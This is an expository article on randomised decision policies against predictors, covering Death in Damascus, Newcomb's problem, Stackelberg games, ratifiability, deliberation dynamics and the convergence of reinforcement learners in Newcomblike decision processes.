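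The advance value V is upper semicontinuous if, whenever policies σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … approach a policy σ and their values approach some number, V(σ) is at least that number. This means V can jump up at the limit but not down. Every continuous function is upper semicontinuous.

Let M be the least upper bound of V, and take a sequence of policies whose values approach M. Because the set of available policies is compact, some subsequence converges to a policy σ* in the set. Because V is upper semicontinuous, V(σ*) is at least M. No policy has a value greater than M, so V(σ*) equals M and σ* is a best policy.

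With finitely many actions and states, V(σ) = Σ_a σ(a) Σ_s P(s|σ) u(a, s) is continuous, and so has a maximum, whenever the probabilities P(s|σ) are continuous in σ. This means that a small change in the agent's policy produces only a small change in how likely each response is. Without this condition, an agent that can randomise may have no best policy. An agent restricted to deterministic policies always has one, because a finite list of values has a largest member.

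In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) apply the same argument to agents that act repeatedly. Their model has finitely many states and actions, and both the rewards and the transitions between states may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. A reward t rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. A best policy exists if the rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, but may not exist otherwise.

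The argument also covers an agent whose policy depends on everything it has observed so far, as long as each round has finitely many possible observations. A policy is then an infinite list of probabilities, one set for each possible history. Two policies count as close if they nearly agree on all histories up to some distant round. The set of policies is still compact because any sequence of policies has a subsequence whose probabilities converge for the first history, which in turn has a subsequence whose probabilities also converge for the second history, and so on.

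Discounting limits the effect of distant rounds. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, the rounds from t onwards change the total by at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the rounds from the hundredth onwards change it by less than 0.0003. Without discounting, an agent may have no best policy even when nothing predicts it. Suppose it can stop in any round t and collect 1 − 1/t. It always gains by waiting one more round, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. With γ = 0.9, stopping in round t is worth 0.9ᵗ(1 − 1/t), and the agent does best to stop in round 4.

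### Death in Damascus with unequal cities

An asymmetric version of Death in Damascus illustrates the condition. The man values survival at 2 in Aleppo and 1 in Damascus, and death at 0 in either city.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 2 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo and d the probability that Death does. If the draw is hidden, the man's advance value is

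V = 2p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d.

Against a sampling predictor, d equals p, so V = 3p(1 − p), a smooth curve that peaks at 3/4 when p = 1/2. Although Aleppo is worth more, the man has no reason to go there more often than to Damascus, because Death would follow him in the same proportion. Bell and colleagues use a sampling predictor in a version where the two cities are equally good, and there too the fair coin is the only best policy.

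The man's expected utility is 2p if Death goes to Damascus and 1 − p if Death goes to Aleppo. A minimising predictor picks the smaller, so V = min(2p, 1 − p), which is highest where the two are equal, at p = 1/3. The man's best policy gives him an expected utility of 2/3 and takes him to the better city only one time in three.

As p rises past 1/3, Death switches abruptly from certainly going to Damascus to certainly going to Aleppo. V is still continuous, because Death switches only where both destinations are equally bad for the man. In general, the minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, so a best policy always exists against a minimising predictor with finitely many responses. This is why the minimax theorem can be stated with a maximum.

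A majority predictor sends Death to Damascus if p is below 1/2 and to Aleppo if it is above. V is 2p on the lower side and 1 − p on the upper side, so it approaches 1 as p rises towards 1/2 and drops to just under 1/2 once p passes it. Whether a best policy exists depends on where Death goes when p is exactly 1/2. If Death goes to Damascus, the fair coin (p = 1/2) is worth 1 and is the best policy. V still jumps at 1/2, but it is upper semicontinuous, which is enough for the proof. If Death goes to Aleppo, the fair coin is worth only 1/2, and if Death chooses between the cities with a fair coin of its own, it is worth 3/4. Under either of the last two rules, the least upper bound is still 1, but no policy reaches it.

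| Probability of going to Aleppo | Sampling predictor | Minimising predictor | Majority predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.49 | 0.750 | 0.510 | 0.980 |
| 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.5, 0.75 or 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.750 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 1/3, the man gets 2/3 against all three predictors, because V does not depend on d there. A man who does not know which kind of predictor Death is can therefore guarantee himself 2/3 by choosing p = 1/3. If he knows that Death is a majority predictor, he can get almost 1.

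### Near-optimal policies

When no policy is best, an agent can use a near-optimal one, whose value is within a small amount ε of the least upper bound of V. Such a policy exists for every positive ε, even if V has jumps, because otherwise a smaller number would be an upper bound. Against the majority predictor, the man gets within ε of 1 by setting p to (1 − ε)/2. For example, p = 0.495 gets him 0.99.

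The problem doesn't determine how small ε should be, but in practice he has a reason not to make it too small. At p = 0.499 his policy is worth 0.998, but if his coin is off by 0.002 and he goes to Aleppo with probability 0.501, it is worth 0.499. The same happens if Death misreads the probability by that much.

Errors of this kind can restore a best policy. Suppose Death's reading of p is wrong by a random amount, spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01. The probability that Death goes to Aleppo then rises steadily from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0.49 to 0.51. V now has a steep slope instead of a jump, and it reaches its maximum of 0.98 at p = 0.49.

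Bell and colleagues think that many realistic environments are continuous for a similar reason. An environment with access to an agent's source code may be unable to work out the exact probabilities, but it can estimate them by running the code repeatedly. Suppose Death runs the man's policy an odd number of times and acts on the majority result. For any fixed number of runs, d is a polynomial in p, so V is continuous and a best policy exists.

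| Number of runs | Best probability of going to Aleppo | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 10,001 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

With one run, Death is a sampling predictor. As the number of runs grows, the value rises towards 1 and the best probability rises towards 1/2. A best policy fails to exist only in the limit, when Death can distinguish every probability below 1/2 from 1/2 itself.

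### Ties between people with their own interests

The jump seen with the majority predictor also appears whenever a person reads the agent's policy and responds out of self-interest. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower learns its probabilities and chooses a best response. Security agencies have used such models to randomise airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals to flights.

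In *Lecture Note 16*, Kroer (2022) gives the example of an inspector who wants to deter cheating. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Cheat | Do not cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Do not inspect | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector inspects with probability x, the other party's expected payoff is 1 − 10x from cheating and 0 from honesty. They therefore stay honest if x is above 1/10, which gives the inspector −x, and cheat if x is below 1/10, which gives the inspector −10 + 4x. At exactly 1/10 they are indifferent. If they then stay honest, inspecting with probability 1/10 is the inspector's best policy, with an expected payoff of −0.1. If they cheat, that policy gives the inspector −9.6, and no best policy exists because the inspector can improve on any x above 1/10 by choosing a slightly smaller one that is still above 1/10.

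In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and Kroer notes that one always exists. A *weak* equilibrium, with ties broken against the leader, may not exist. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves the same two results for a defender who places sensors in a network at random, against an attacker who knows the probabilities but not today's placement. The proof for favourable ties divides the defender's policies into regions, one for each possible attacker response, containing the policies to which that response is a best reply, even if tied. Each region is compact and the defender's payoff is linear on it, so each has a best policy, and the best of these finitely many policies is best overall. If ties go against the defender, policies on a boundary between regions may take the lower of two values, so V can drop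 there. The paper stresses that this drop is the only reason a best policy may not exist, since the set of policies is compact in both cases.

The drop cannot occur in a zero-sum game, because two responses that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader. This was the case for Death's two responses at p = 1/3.

Outside zero-sum games, ties that can hurt the leader are the normal case. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, hold the follower's payoffs fixed and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. They prove that, with probability 1, the leader has exactly one best commitment under favourable ties, and that it is either deterministic or unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response to it that is worse for the leader. The leader's payoff is linear in her policy while the follower's response stays the same,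 so she can keep improving her policy by moving in a straight line until either it becomes deterministic or the follower is about to switch. The leader's loss if the follower chooses the worse response is seldom small. If her payoffs range from −W to W, the probability that her best policy is randomised and this loss is at most Δ shrinks in proportion to Δ/W.

Bulinski and colleagues also discuss the usual defence of favourable ties, a theorem of Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir. For almost all payoffs, a leader who faces unfavourable ties can get as close as she likes to the value she would have with favourable ones. The exceptions include a follower who does not care what happens, since no adjustment by the leader can break that tie. The inspector can get close by inspecting with probability 0.101. The theorem shows that near-optimal policies are a good fallback if the follower is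 exactly rational. But a follower who thinks that 0.101 is really 0.099 will cheat, and the inspector will lose about 9.6 to save a thousandth. Bulinski and colleagues therefore recommend policies that do well even if the follower's response is only approximately optimal.

### Newcomb's problem with a coin

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem covers only people who will take one box and people who will take both, so we have to add a rule for people who will toss a coin. Let q again be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box.

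The narrator of the blog post *Cheating Omega* assumes a majority predictor. He will toss two quantum coins and take both boxes only if both land tails. Taking one box is then three times as likely as taking both, so the predictor fills the opaque box, and one time in four he collects the other $1,000 as well. His average is $1,000,250. If the predictor fills the box only when q is greater than 1/2, the advance value in dollars is

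V = 1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − q) if q > 1/2, and V = 1,000(1 − q) otherwise.

As q falls towards 1/2, V approaches $1,000,500, but at 1/2 it drops to $500, so no policy is best. An agent that sets q very close to 1/2 to gain the last few cents could lose a million dollars through a small error. Randomising still helps when the predictor is less reliable. If the predictor reverses its prediction at random 1% of the time, the two-coin policy earns $990,250, again $250 more than always taking one box.

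A best policy exists if the predictor also fills the box when q is exactly 1/2. Flipping a fair coin then has an expected payoff of $1,000,500, and no other policy does better.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different rule when a student asked why one could not escape the paradox by tossing a coin. In the version in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the predictor fills the box with probability q. The agent then gets $1,000,000 with probability q², $1,001,000 with probability q(1 − q), $1,000 with probability (1 − q)² and otherwise nothing. The average is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), the same straight line as for a sampling predictor, and it is highest at q = 1. Aaronson concludes that randomness does not change the problem in any important way. In the comments on an earlier blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, he concedes that the predictor cannot always be right about someone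 who tosses a coin. He argues that it does not need to be, because knowing the probabilities is enough to set the payoffs correctly.

Nozick's rule, under which the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, also makes q = 1 the best policy. V is $1,000,000 at q = 1 and at most $1,000 for every other q. V is therefore discontinuous at q = 1, but it is still upper semicontinuous because the jump there is upwards.

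*Newcomb's Problem*, on the website Arbital, suggests replacing Nozick's rule with a predictor that can foresee how the coin lands. The agent then receives $1,000,000 whenever the coin selects one box and $1,000 whenever it selects both. The average payoff is the same as under Aaronson's rule for every q, but the agent can no longer receive nothing or $1,001,000.

| The predictor fills the opaque box | Least upper bound | Best policy |
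|---|---|---|
| if q is greater than 1/2 | $1,000,500 | none |
| if q is at least 1/2 | $1,000,500 | fair coin |
| with probability q (Aaronson) | $1,000,000 | always one box |
| only for those certain to take one box (Nozick) | $1,000,000 | always one box |
| if the coin will select one box (Arbital) | $1,000,000 | always one box |

These results assume that q = 1 is possible. One reader of *Cheating Omega* denied this, because something could always interfere with the agent's choice. If the agent can reach every probability below 1 but not 1 itself, the set of policies is not compact, and there is no best policy under Aaronson's rule either. If there is some minimum chance of a slip, say one in a million, the set is compact again and the agent should keep slips to that minimum. Under Nozick's rule, such an agent would always find the box empty if the predictor counted slips as randomising,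 but Nozick had in mind people who consciously leave the choice to chance.

### Neal on randomising

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) argues against Nozick's rule by comparing it to a rule that the box will be empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. Everyone would find that rule odd, and he finds it just as odd to forbid randomising, which people commonly do in games.

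Neal recognises that allowing coins can break a condition of Newcomb's problem, which normally requires the predictor to be equally accurate whichever action the agent takes, given everything the agent knows. He imagines that half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart, and predicts the likelier action for each, is right 80% of the time. To an outside observer, the predictor is also right for about 80% of those who take one box and about 80% of those who take both. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expects him to take one box, so from his point of view the prediction is certainly right if he takes one box and certainly wrong if he takes both.

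Neal therefore requires only that the predictor's overall accuracy stay the same given everything the agent knows, including any decision to randomise. Accuracy may differ between the two actions. The participant in the example satisfies this weaker requirement, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The change matters because the evidential case for taking one box depends on that choice being a sign that the opaque box is full, and for this participant the box is full either way.

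In the standard problem, Neal sees no reason for anyone to randomise, because the usual arguments lead to a strict preference for one box or for two. He finds a reason in a case where the predictor relies on several unreliable simulations. Suppose it simulates the agent three times and fills the box if at least two of the simulated agents take one box. The real agent and the simulated ones all randomise with the same probability q, independently of one another. The box is full with probability 3q² − 2q³, so

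V = 1,000,000(3q² − 2q³) + 1,000(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero where q(1 − q) = 1/6,000. The best q is about 0.99983, and it is worth $1,000,000.08.

The eight cents come from the majority vote. Let e be the small probability of taking both boxes. The real agent gains 1,000e dollars on average from the transparent box. The opaque box is empty only if at least two simulated agents take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e², so the expected loss is about 3,000,000e² dollars. The gain is larger than the loss when e is small enough. With a single simulation, the expected loss would be 1,000,000e dollars, which is always more than the gain, so Aaronson's rule gives no reason to randomise.

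The agent gains more from randomising as the number of simulations increases. With 101 simulations, the best policy is to take both boxes about 30% of the time, which gains nearly $290 over always taking one box. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the gain approaches the $500 that tempted the narrator of *Cheating Omega*.

Neal also checks whether the agent would want to use this q while deliberating. He assumes that an accurately simulated person is conscious and cannot tell that he is a simulation. With three simulated agents and one real one, each thinks there is a 1/4 chance that he is real, in which case taking one box costs him $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance that he is a simulation, and his choice then matters only if the other two simulated agents disagree, which has probability 2q(1 − q). The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

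−(1/4) × 1,000 + (3/4) × 2q(1 − q) × 1,000,000,

and this is zero at exactly the q that maximises V. If q were a little higher, he would prefer to take both boxes, and if it were a little lower he would prefer to take one, so small departures correct themselves. Neal takes the example to refute the idea that a person and his simulations must always choose alike. That conclusion depends on each simulated agent having its own random bits. If the predictor could copy the real agent's bits as well, all four would make the same choice and the eight cents would vanish.

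### Penalties for randomising as such

Arbital criticises Nozick's rule because it "violates algorithm-independence". On this view, a fair problem should reward agents for what they do, not for the procedure they use to choose it. Otherwise one could make any decision theory fail by inventing a predictor who penalises its followers.

Nozick's rule does not clearly break this principle. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between one box and two has a different policy from someone who always takes one, and the predictor can respond to that difference without considering how either of them thinks. A majority predictor also treats people differently according to their probabilities, but its threshold is 1/2 instead of 1. The principle would rule out a predictor who left the box empty for a woman who tosses a coin but takes one box however it lands, because her policy is the same as an ordinary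 one-boxer's. Neal's rule about logarithms is unfair in the same way, which makes his analogy weaker than it looks, because a person can think about logarithms and still be certain to take one box.

His charge that the rule lacks a motive is stronger. The rule mainly serves to preserve the predictor's record of accuracy, since no predictor can be nearly always right about people who toss a coin it cannot foresee. Aaronson's rule covers these people without treating them as a special case. It also preserves the original conflict, since, as Neal observes, EDT recommends q = 1 under it and CDT recommends q = 0. But the predictor may then be right only half the time about an agent who tosses a fair coin.

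How much the penalty matters depends on what the problem is meant to test. In Newcomb's problem it does little harm, because neither EDT nor CDT favours randomising. In Death in Damascus, the agent can survive only by randomising. If Death could recognise randomisers and was sure to catch them, every policy would be worth 0, and the problem could not show that one theory was better than another. The adversarial offer is an intermediate case. If the seller empties both boxes for randomisers, a buyer can still refuse to deal, so the problem still separates agents who walk away from agents who pay, but it no longer tests whether randomising helps.

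An agent who maximises advance value has no special difficulty with a known penalty, because V already includes the predictor's response. It is worse off if it does not know which rule applies. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks that the predictor probably goes by the majority but may follow Nozick's rule. Compared with one-boxing for certain, randomising with q just above 1/2 gains nearly $500 under the majority rule and loses slightly more than $999,500 under Nozick's. If the probability of Nozick's rule is 1 in 2,000 or more, no randomised policy has a higher expected payoff than one-boxing for certain.

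## Whether the agent can endorse its policy when it acts

In Death in Damascus with unequal cities, the man's best policy against a sampling predictor is a fair coin, which is worth 3/4. Suppose he has adopted this policy and the coin selects Damascus. He knows his own policy, so he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Going to Aleppo would be worth 1 on average and staying in Damascus only 1/2. Death has already chosen a city, and the man cannot affect that choice. If he follows CDT, he will ignore the coin and leave for Aleppo.

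However, a man who reasons like this whenever the coin selects Damascus always goes to Aleppo. If Death has run his policy, Death will be there too, and the man gets nothing.

### Ratifiable policies

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such conflicts in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). The agent supposes that he has finally decided on an option, revises his beliefs to fit, and checks whether another option now looks better. If none does, the option is ratifiable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this precise. Let U(B|A) be the expected utility of doing B, given the beliefs the agent would have after deciding on A:

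U(B|A) = Σ_s P(s|A) u(B, s).

Option A is ratifiable if U(A|A) is at least as large as U(B|A) for every available B. The agent treats his decision as evidence about the state, as in EDT, but compares acts assuming that they do not affect the state, as in CDT.

Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that his evidential theory sometimes recommended the wrong act, and he hoped that ratifiability would correct it. Two-boxing is ratifiable, but one-boxing is not, because an agent who has decided to one-box would still get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable, because deciding to go to either one is evidence that Death will be there.

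A randomised policy is ratifiable if every action it might produce is causally best, given that the agent has this policy. Let p again be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo. Against a sampling predictor, Aleppo is worth 2(1 − p) and Damascus is worth p. A policy that uses both cities is ratifiable only if these are equal:

2(1 − p) = p, so p = 2/3.

Each city is then worth 2/3, and so is the policy. The man can have a policy worth 3/4 or one that he will endorse when he acts, but not both.

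### Why the best policy may not be ratifiable

A small increase in p affects the man's advance value, V, in two ways. It moves some probability from Damascus to Aleppo, which changes V at the rate 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. It also makes Death more likely to go to Aleppo, which makes Aleppo worse and Damascus better and changes V at the rate −2p + (1 − p), or 1 − 3p. A mixture is ratifiable when the first rate is zero, at p = 2/3, and best when the sum of the two rates, 3 − 6p, is zero, at p = 1/2. At p = 1/2, the man would gain by shifting probability towards Aleppo if Death's probabilities stayed fixed, but the change in Death's probabilities exactly cancels that gain.

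The ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In Bell and colleagues' version, escaping Death is worth 10 in either city, while being caught is worth 5 in Aleppo and 0 in Damascus. Going to Aleppo two thirds of the time is then both ratifiable and best. With two cities and a sampling predictor, a ratifiable mixture is also best only if escape is worth the same in both cities. The two policies differ in the example above because escape is worth 2 in one city and 1 in the other.

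The gap can be far larger than the difference between 2/3 and 3/4. If a sampling predictor fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which is worth $1,000, while always taking one box is worth $1,000,000.

In a zero-sum problem with a minimising predictor, the agent can endorse its best policy when it acts. The man's best policy is p = 1/3, at which his expected utility does not depend on where Death goes, so Death may respond with any mixture of the two cities. If Death goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3, both cities are worth 2/3 to the man and his policy is ratifiable.

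The same argument works in every finite zero-sum game. Let v be the value of the game. By the minimax theorem, the predictor has a response that limits the agent to at most v whatever the agent does, and the agent's best policy earns at least v against every response. When the agent follows this policy and the predictor gives this response, the agent earns exactly v and no action would earn more, so every action the policy uses is causally best. Bell and colleagues also note the converse, that against an opponent who sees the policy and picks among best responses, only a policy that maximises the guaranteed minimum can be ratifiable.

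The result depends on how the predictor breaks ties. If Death always went to Damascus when p = 1/3, the policy would still be worth 2/3, but the man would prefer to go to Aleppo for certain.

### Mixed acts and deliberation

Harper built ratifiability into CDT. His rule is to choose, from among the ratifiable options, one with the highest causal expected utility, and he counts randomised policies as options. He regards cases with no ratifiable option as pathological and accepts that the theory recommends nothing in them. He answers the objection that CDT needs randomisation to give an answer in Death in Damascus by replying that the theory of zero-sum games needs it too, and that nobody considers this a defect.

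The philosopher Reed Richter had offered a counterexample. You and a partner each choose between two options, and you expect your partner to do whatever you do. You both get 10 if you both choose the first option, 100 if you choose differently, and −1,000 if you both choose the second. Richter thought you should obviously take the first option, but CDT cannot endorse that choice because it is unstable. Harper assumes your partner will also copy a mixture. Choosing the first option with probability 0.9244 is then ratifiable and earns 16.8 on average, more than any other policy.

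His other example supports him less than he suggests. In a game devised by Skyrms, you choose one of three shells and keep whatever is under it. A predictor has placed the money based on which shell it expects you to choose.

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Pick shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Pick shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

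Shell 1 is the only ratifiable deterministic choice, and it yields ten cents. With a sampling predictor, picking shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, and it earns $73.33 on average. Harper thinks this mixture looks like the rational choice, but picking shell 2 with probability 13/27 and shell 3 otherwise would earn about $82.59 on average.

An agent may arrive at a ratifiable mixture simply by thinking. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent starts with some probability of doing each act and works out each act's expected utility, given what those probabilities suggest about the state. He also works out the expected utility of his present state of indecision, which is normally the average over the acts. He then becomes more inclined towards any act that beats this average, updates his beliefs about the state, and repeats the calculation. According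 to one of Skyrms's rules, which Harper reports, the new probability of act A is

(k P(A) + C(A)) / (k + Σ_B C(B)),

where C(A) is the amount by which A beats the average, or zero if it doesn't, and k measures the agent's caution. The table shows what happens when the man begins with the fair coin, Death is a sampling predictor and k is 1.

| Round | Probability of Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of indecision |
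|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.741 | 0.630 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.711 | 0.644 | 0.688 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The man starts with the best policy. In each round he raises the probability of going to the city that looks better, and his prospects get worse. He stops when he reaches the ratifiable policy.

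*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) uses this model to defend the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. In its example, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so he expects pressing to be worth 8.9. But he thinks that 90% of people who would press the button are psychopaths and that nobody who refrains is one. Once he has decided to press, he expects pressing to be worth −89. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath and wants to press after all.

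With these figures, Johnny stops revising his probabilities when he gives himself a 1 in 11 chance of being a psychopath and about a 10% chance of pressing. Arntzenius proves that such an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the agent's rule for revising probabilities is continuous. If there are several equilibria, he recommends the one with the highest utility. His proof does not cover a predictor who rewards any degree of indecision and punishes complete certainty, because the predictor's response is discontinuous. He argues that no physical system could implement such a predictor if the laws of nature are continuous.

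Skyrms himself is more cautious about whether a ratifiable option will be available. He describes a mean demon who has predicted which of two acts an agent will choose. If the prediction is right, she loses 50 for the first act or 100 for the second. If it is wrong, she loses nothing, so neither act is ratifiable. He proves that an agent who knows that she will maximise expected utility, and how she will break ties, must be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. An agent facing the mean demon without a coin therefore cannot know both of these things about herself. A free hidden coin would solve the problem, but Skyrms warns against assuming that one is available, since the demon might foresee its use or its result, or the coin might cost more than it is worth.

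### Whether indecision can be a choice

Even if deliberation settles at p = 2/3, the man must still go somewhere. Being two-thirds inclined to visit Aleppo is a state of mind, and it seems strange for a theory of choice to recommend it as if it were an act. Arntzenius takes this objection seriously. For him, a mixed decision consists of the probabilities that an agent assigns to her own acts when she finishes deliberating, and he admits that his theory therefore evaluates those probabilities instead of the acts. He prefers this to saying that the agent lets a chance device choose, because people rarely have one. If they did, each setting of the device would be an additional act, and they would face a different decision problem.

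Harper thinks that indecision can replace a randomising device. If a man's reasoning shapes his intentions and he then has to choose on a whim, he will go to each city with the probability that choice had when he stopped deliberating. The blog post *Dicing with death* gives a similar account, in which deliberation ends undecided and the tie is broken by some other mechanism that looks random to the agent.

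This reply works only if the tie-breaking is hidden. Otherwise the man is sure to die if he remains undecided, so either city looks better than indecision. *Dicing with death* concludes that there may then be no stable choice or stable state of indecision. CDT must then either give no recommendation or add a rule for ranking unstable states.

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, develops this into an objection to Arntzenius. A game-show host has put $100 in one of two boxes, trying to choose the one that the contestant will not open. She gets an extra $10 if she opens box A. Suppose the host reads only her probabilities. He puts the money in B if she favours A with probability above 11/20, in A if the probability is lower, and at exactly 11/20 puts it in A with probability 9/20. Opening either box is then worth $55 to a contestant who opens A with probability 11/20, so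 her policy is ratifiable. (A probability slightly below 11/20 would be worth almost $60.50 in advance, but is not ratifiable.)

If the host can foresee which box the agent will actually open, she never finds the $100. The same policy is then worth only $5.50, because she can win only the $10 for opening A. Arntzenius calculates the value of a mixture by averaging the values of the acts, as though the draw gave the agent no evidence about the state. Plommer shows that this is a mistake when the predictor can foresee the draw, and that no mixture is then ratifiable.

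He extends the point to cases like Johnny's, where nobody makes a prediction. If pressing the button is itself a sign of psychopathy, it remains one when it results from indecision. A 10% chance of pressing is then worth about −9 to Johnny, who would get 0 by not pressing. If he instead tossed a real coin, which has nothing to do with his mental health, pressing the button because of the coin would no longer be evidence that he is a psychopath, and the example would have changed.

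Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, avoids treating indecision as an act. He thinks that agents in these examples go wrong by committing to an act before they have considered all the available evidence about what their acts would cause, including the evidence from their own inclinations. Once they have considered all of it, they may choose any act that is causally best, even if they know they will regret it. At p = 2/3, the man may therefore go to either city.

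This answers the objection, but it gives the man no reason to break the tie unpredictably. If he always breaks it in favour of Aleppo, he follows Joyce's advice, but a sampling predictor catches him every time. The figure of 2/3 is accurate only if he goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time, by a process Death cannot foresee.

### What reinforcement learners converge to

A computer program can adopt a randomised policy by storing probabilities and drawing an action from them. Bell and colleagues asked which policies such a program will learn by trial and error. They call their model a "Newcomblike decision process", in which rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In the paper's example, other drivers cut off a self-driving car more often because they know it is careful.

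The paper studies value-based learners, which estimate the future reward from each action in each state and use these estimates, called Q-values, to select actions. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem requires that the learner come to choose only actions with the highest Q-values, and that the Q-values become accurate for the policy it converges to. Common algorithms such as Q-learning meet the second condition in continuous problems if they keep exploring and use suitable learning rates.

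The theorem holds because a learner whose Q-values become accurate will eventually abandon any action that is worse than another, given the limit policy. But a Q-value measures how well an action does while the agent follows its present policy, so the learner never sees how the environment would respond to a different policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold 10 and the other box always holds 5. A learner that converges will take both boxes and earn 5, although always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

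If the learner stops exploring, it may never discover that an unused action is better. Bell and colleagues prove that the limiting policy must then satisfy only a weaker condition, that all the actions it uses are equally good. Every deterministic policy, including one-boxing, meets this condition, but some optimal policies do not. Suppose that an agent picks action 1 with probability x, that action 2 gives a reward of −100(x − 1/2)², and that action 1 always gives 1 more. The best policy is x = 0.505, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the gain from taking action 1 more often. But at x = 0.505 the agent would rather take action 1 for certain.

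Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy. Some problems have several, with very different values. In one coordination game, the agent earns 2 if it and a sampling predictor both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, with values of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

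A learner may also fail to find a ratifiable policy that exists. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q-value except when it explores, which it does a small fraction of the time, so it cannot settle on tossing a fair coin, the only ratifiable policy in the symmetric version of Death in Damascus. A softmax learner can settle on a mixture because it gives actions with higher Q-values higher probabilities and gradually lowers a "temperature" that controls how strongly it favours them. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action example, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time and learners close to that policy tend to drift away. They proved that a broad class of learners, including softmax learners, almost surely never converge to it.

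Their experiments show both outcomes. In their asymmetric Death in Damascus, softmax learners lowered the temperature in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the round. When α was small enough that the temperature fell slowly, the learners reliably found the policy of going to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Each value of α was tested over at least 20,000 runs.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, in which the learner scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Softmax learners kept changing their policies, and ε-greedy learners cycled through the three moves, staying longer on each as time went on. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind ever settles. A learner that did converge to the only ratifiable policy, an equal mixture, would lose 3 per round on average. Always playing rock would score 0, because the opponent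 would play rock too, but the learner would then discover that paper beats rock.

Even if the policy keeps changing, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may converge. For single-state problems and learners that become almost deterministic, Bell and colleagues prove that the agent must do equally well by always playing any one of the actions with a positive long-run share. Death in Damascus meets this condition because Death catches anyone who always goes to the same city.

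### Learning the best policy instead

Research on performative reinforcement learning studies the same conflict under other names. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment it produces, which makes it ratifiable. A performatively optimal policy has the highest advance value. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods were designed to find only stable policies. These methods repeatedly find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it and let the environment change, much as the man in the table above keeps revising his inclinations.

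Chen and Huang's algorithm compares the total rewards of slightly different policies, each in the environment it produces. In the example with unequal cities, such a learner might try going to Aleppo with probability 0.65 and then 0.67. It would earn 0.683 on average with the first and 0.663 with the second, so it would lower the probability towards 1/2 instead of raising it towards 2/3. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets close to a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly and the agent receives a large enough bonus for randomising. The bonus is a limitation because the policy that maximises reward plus bonus may not maximise reward alone.

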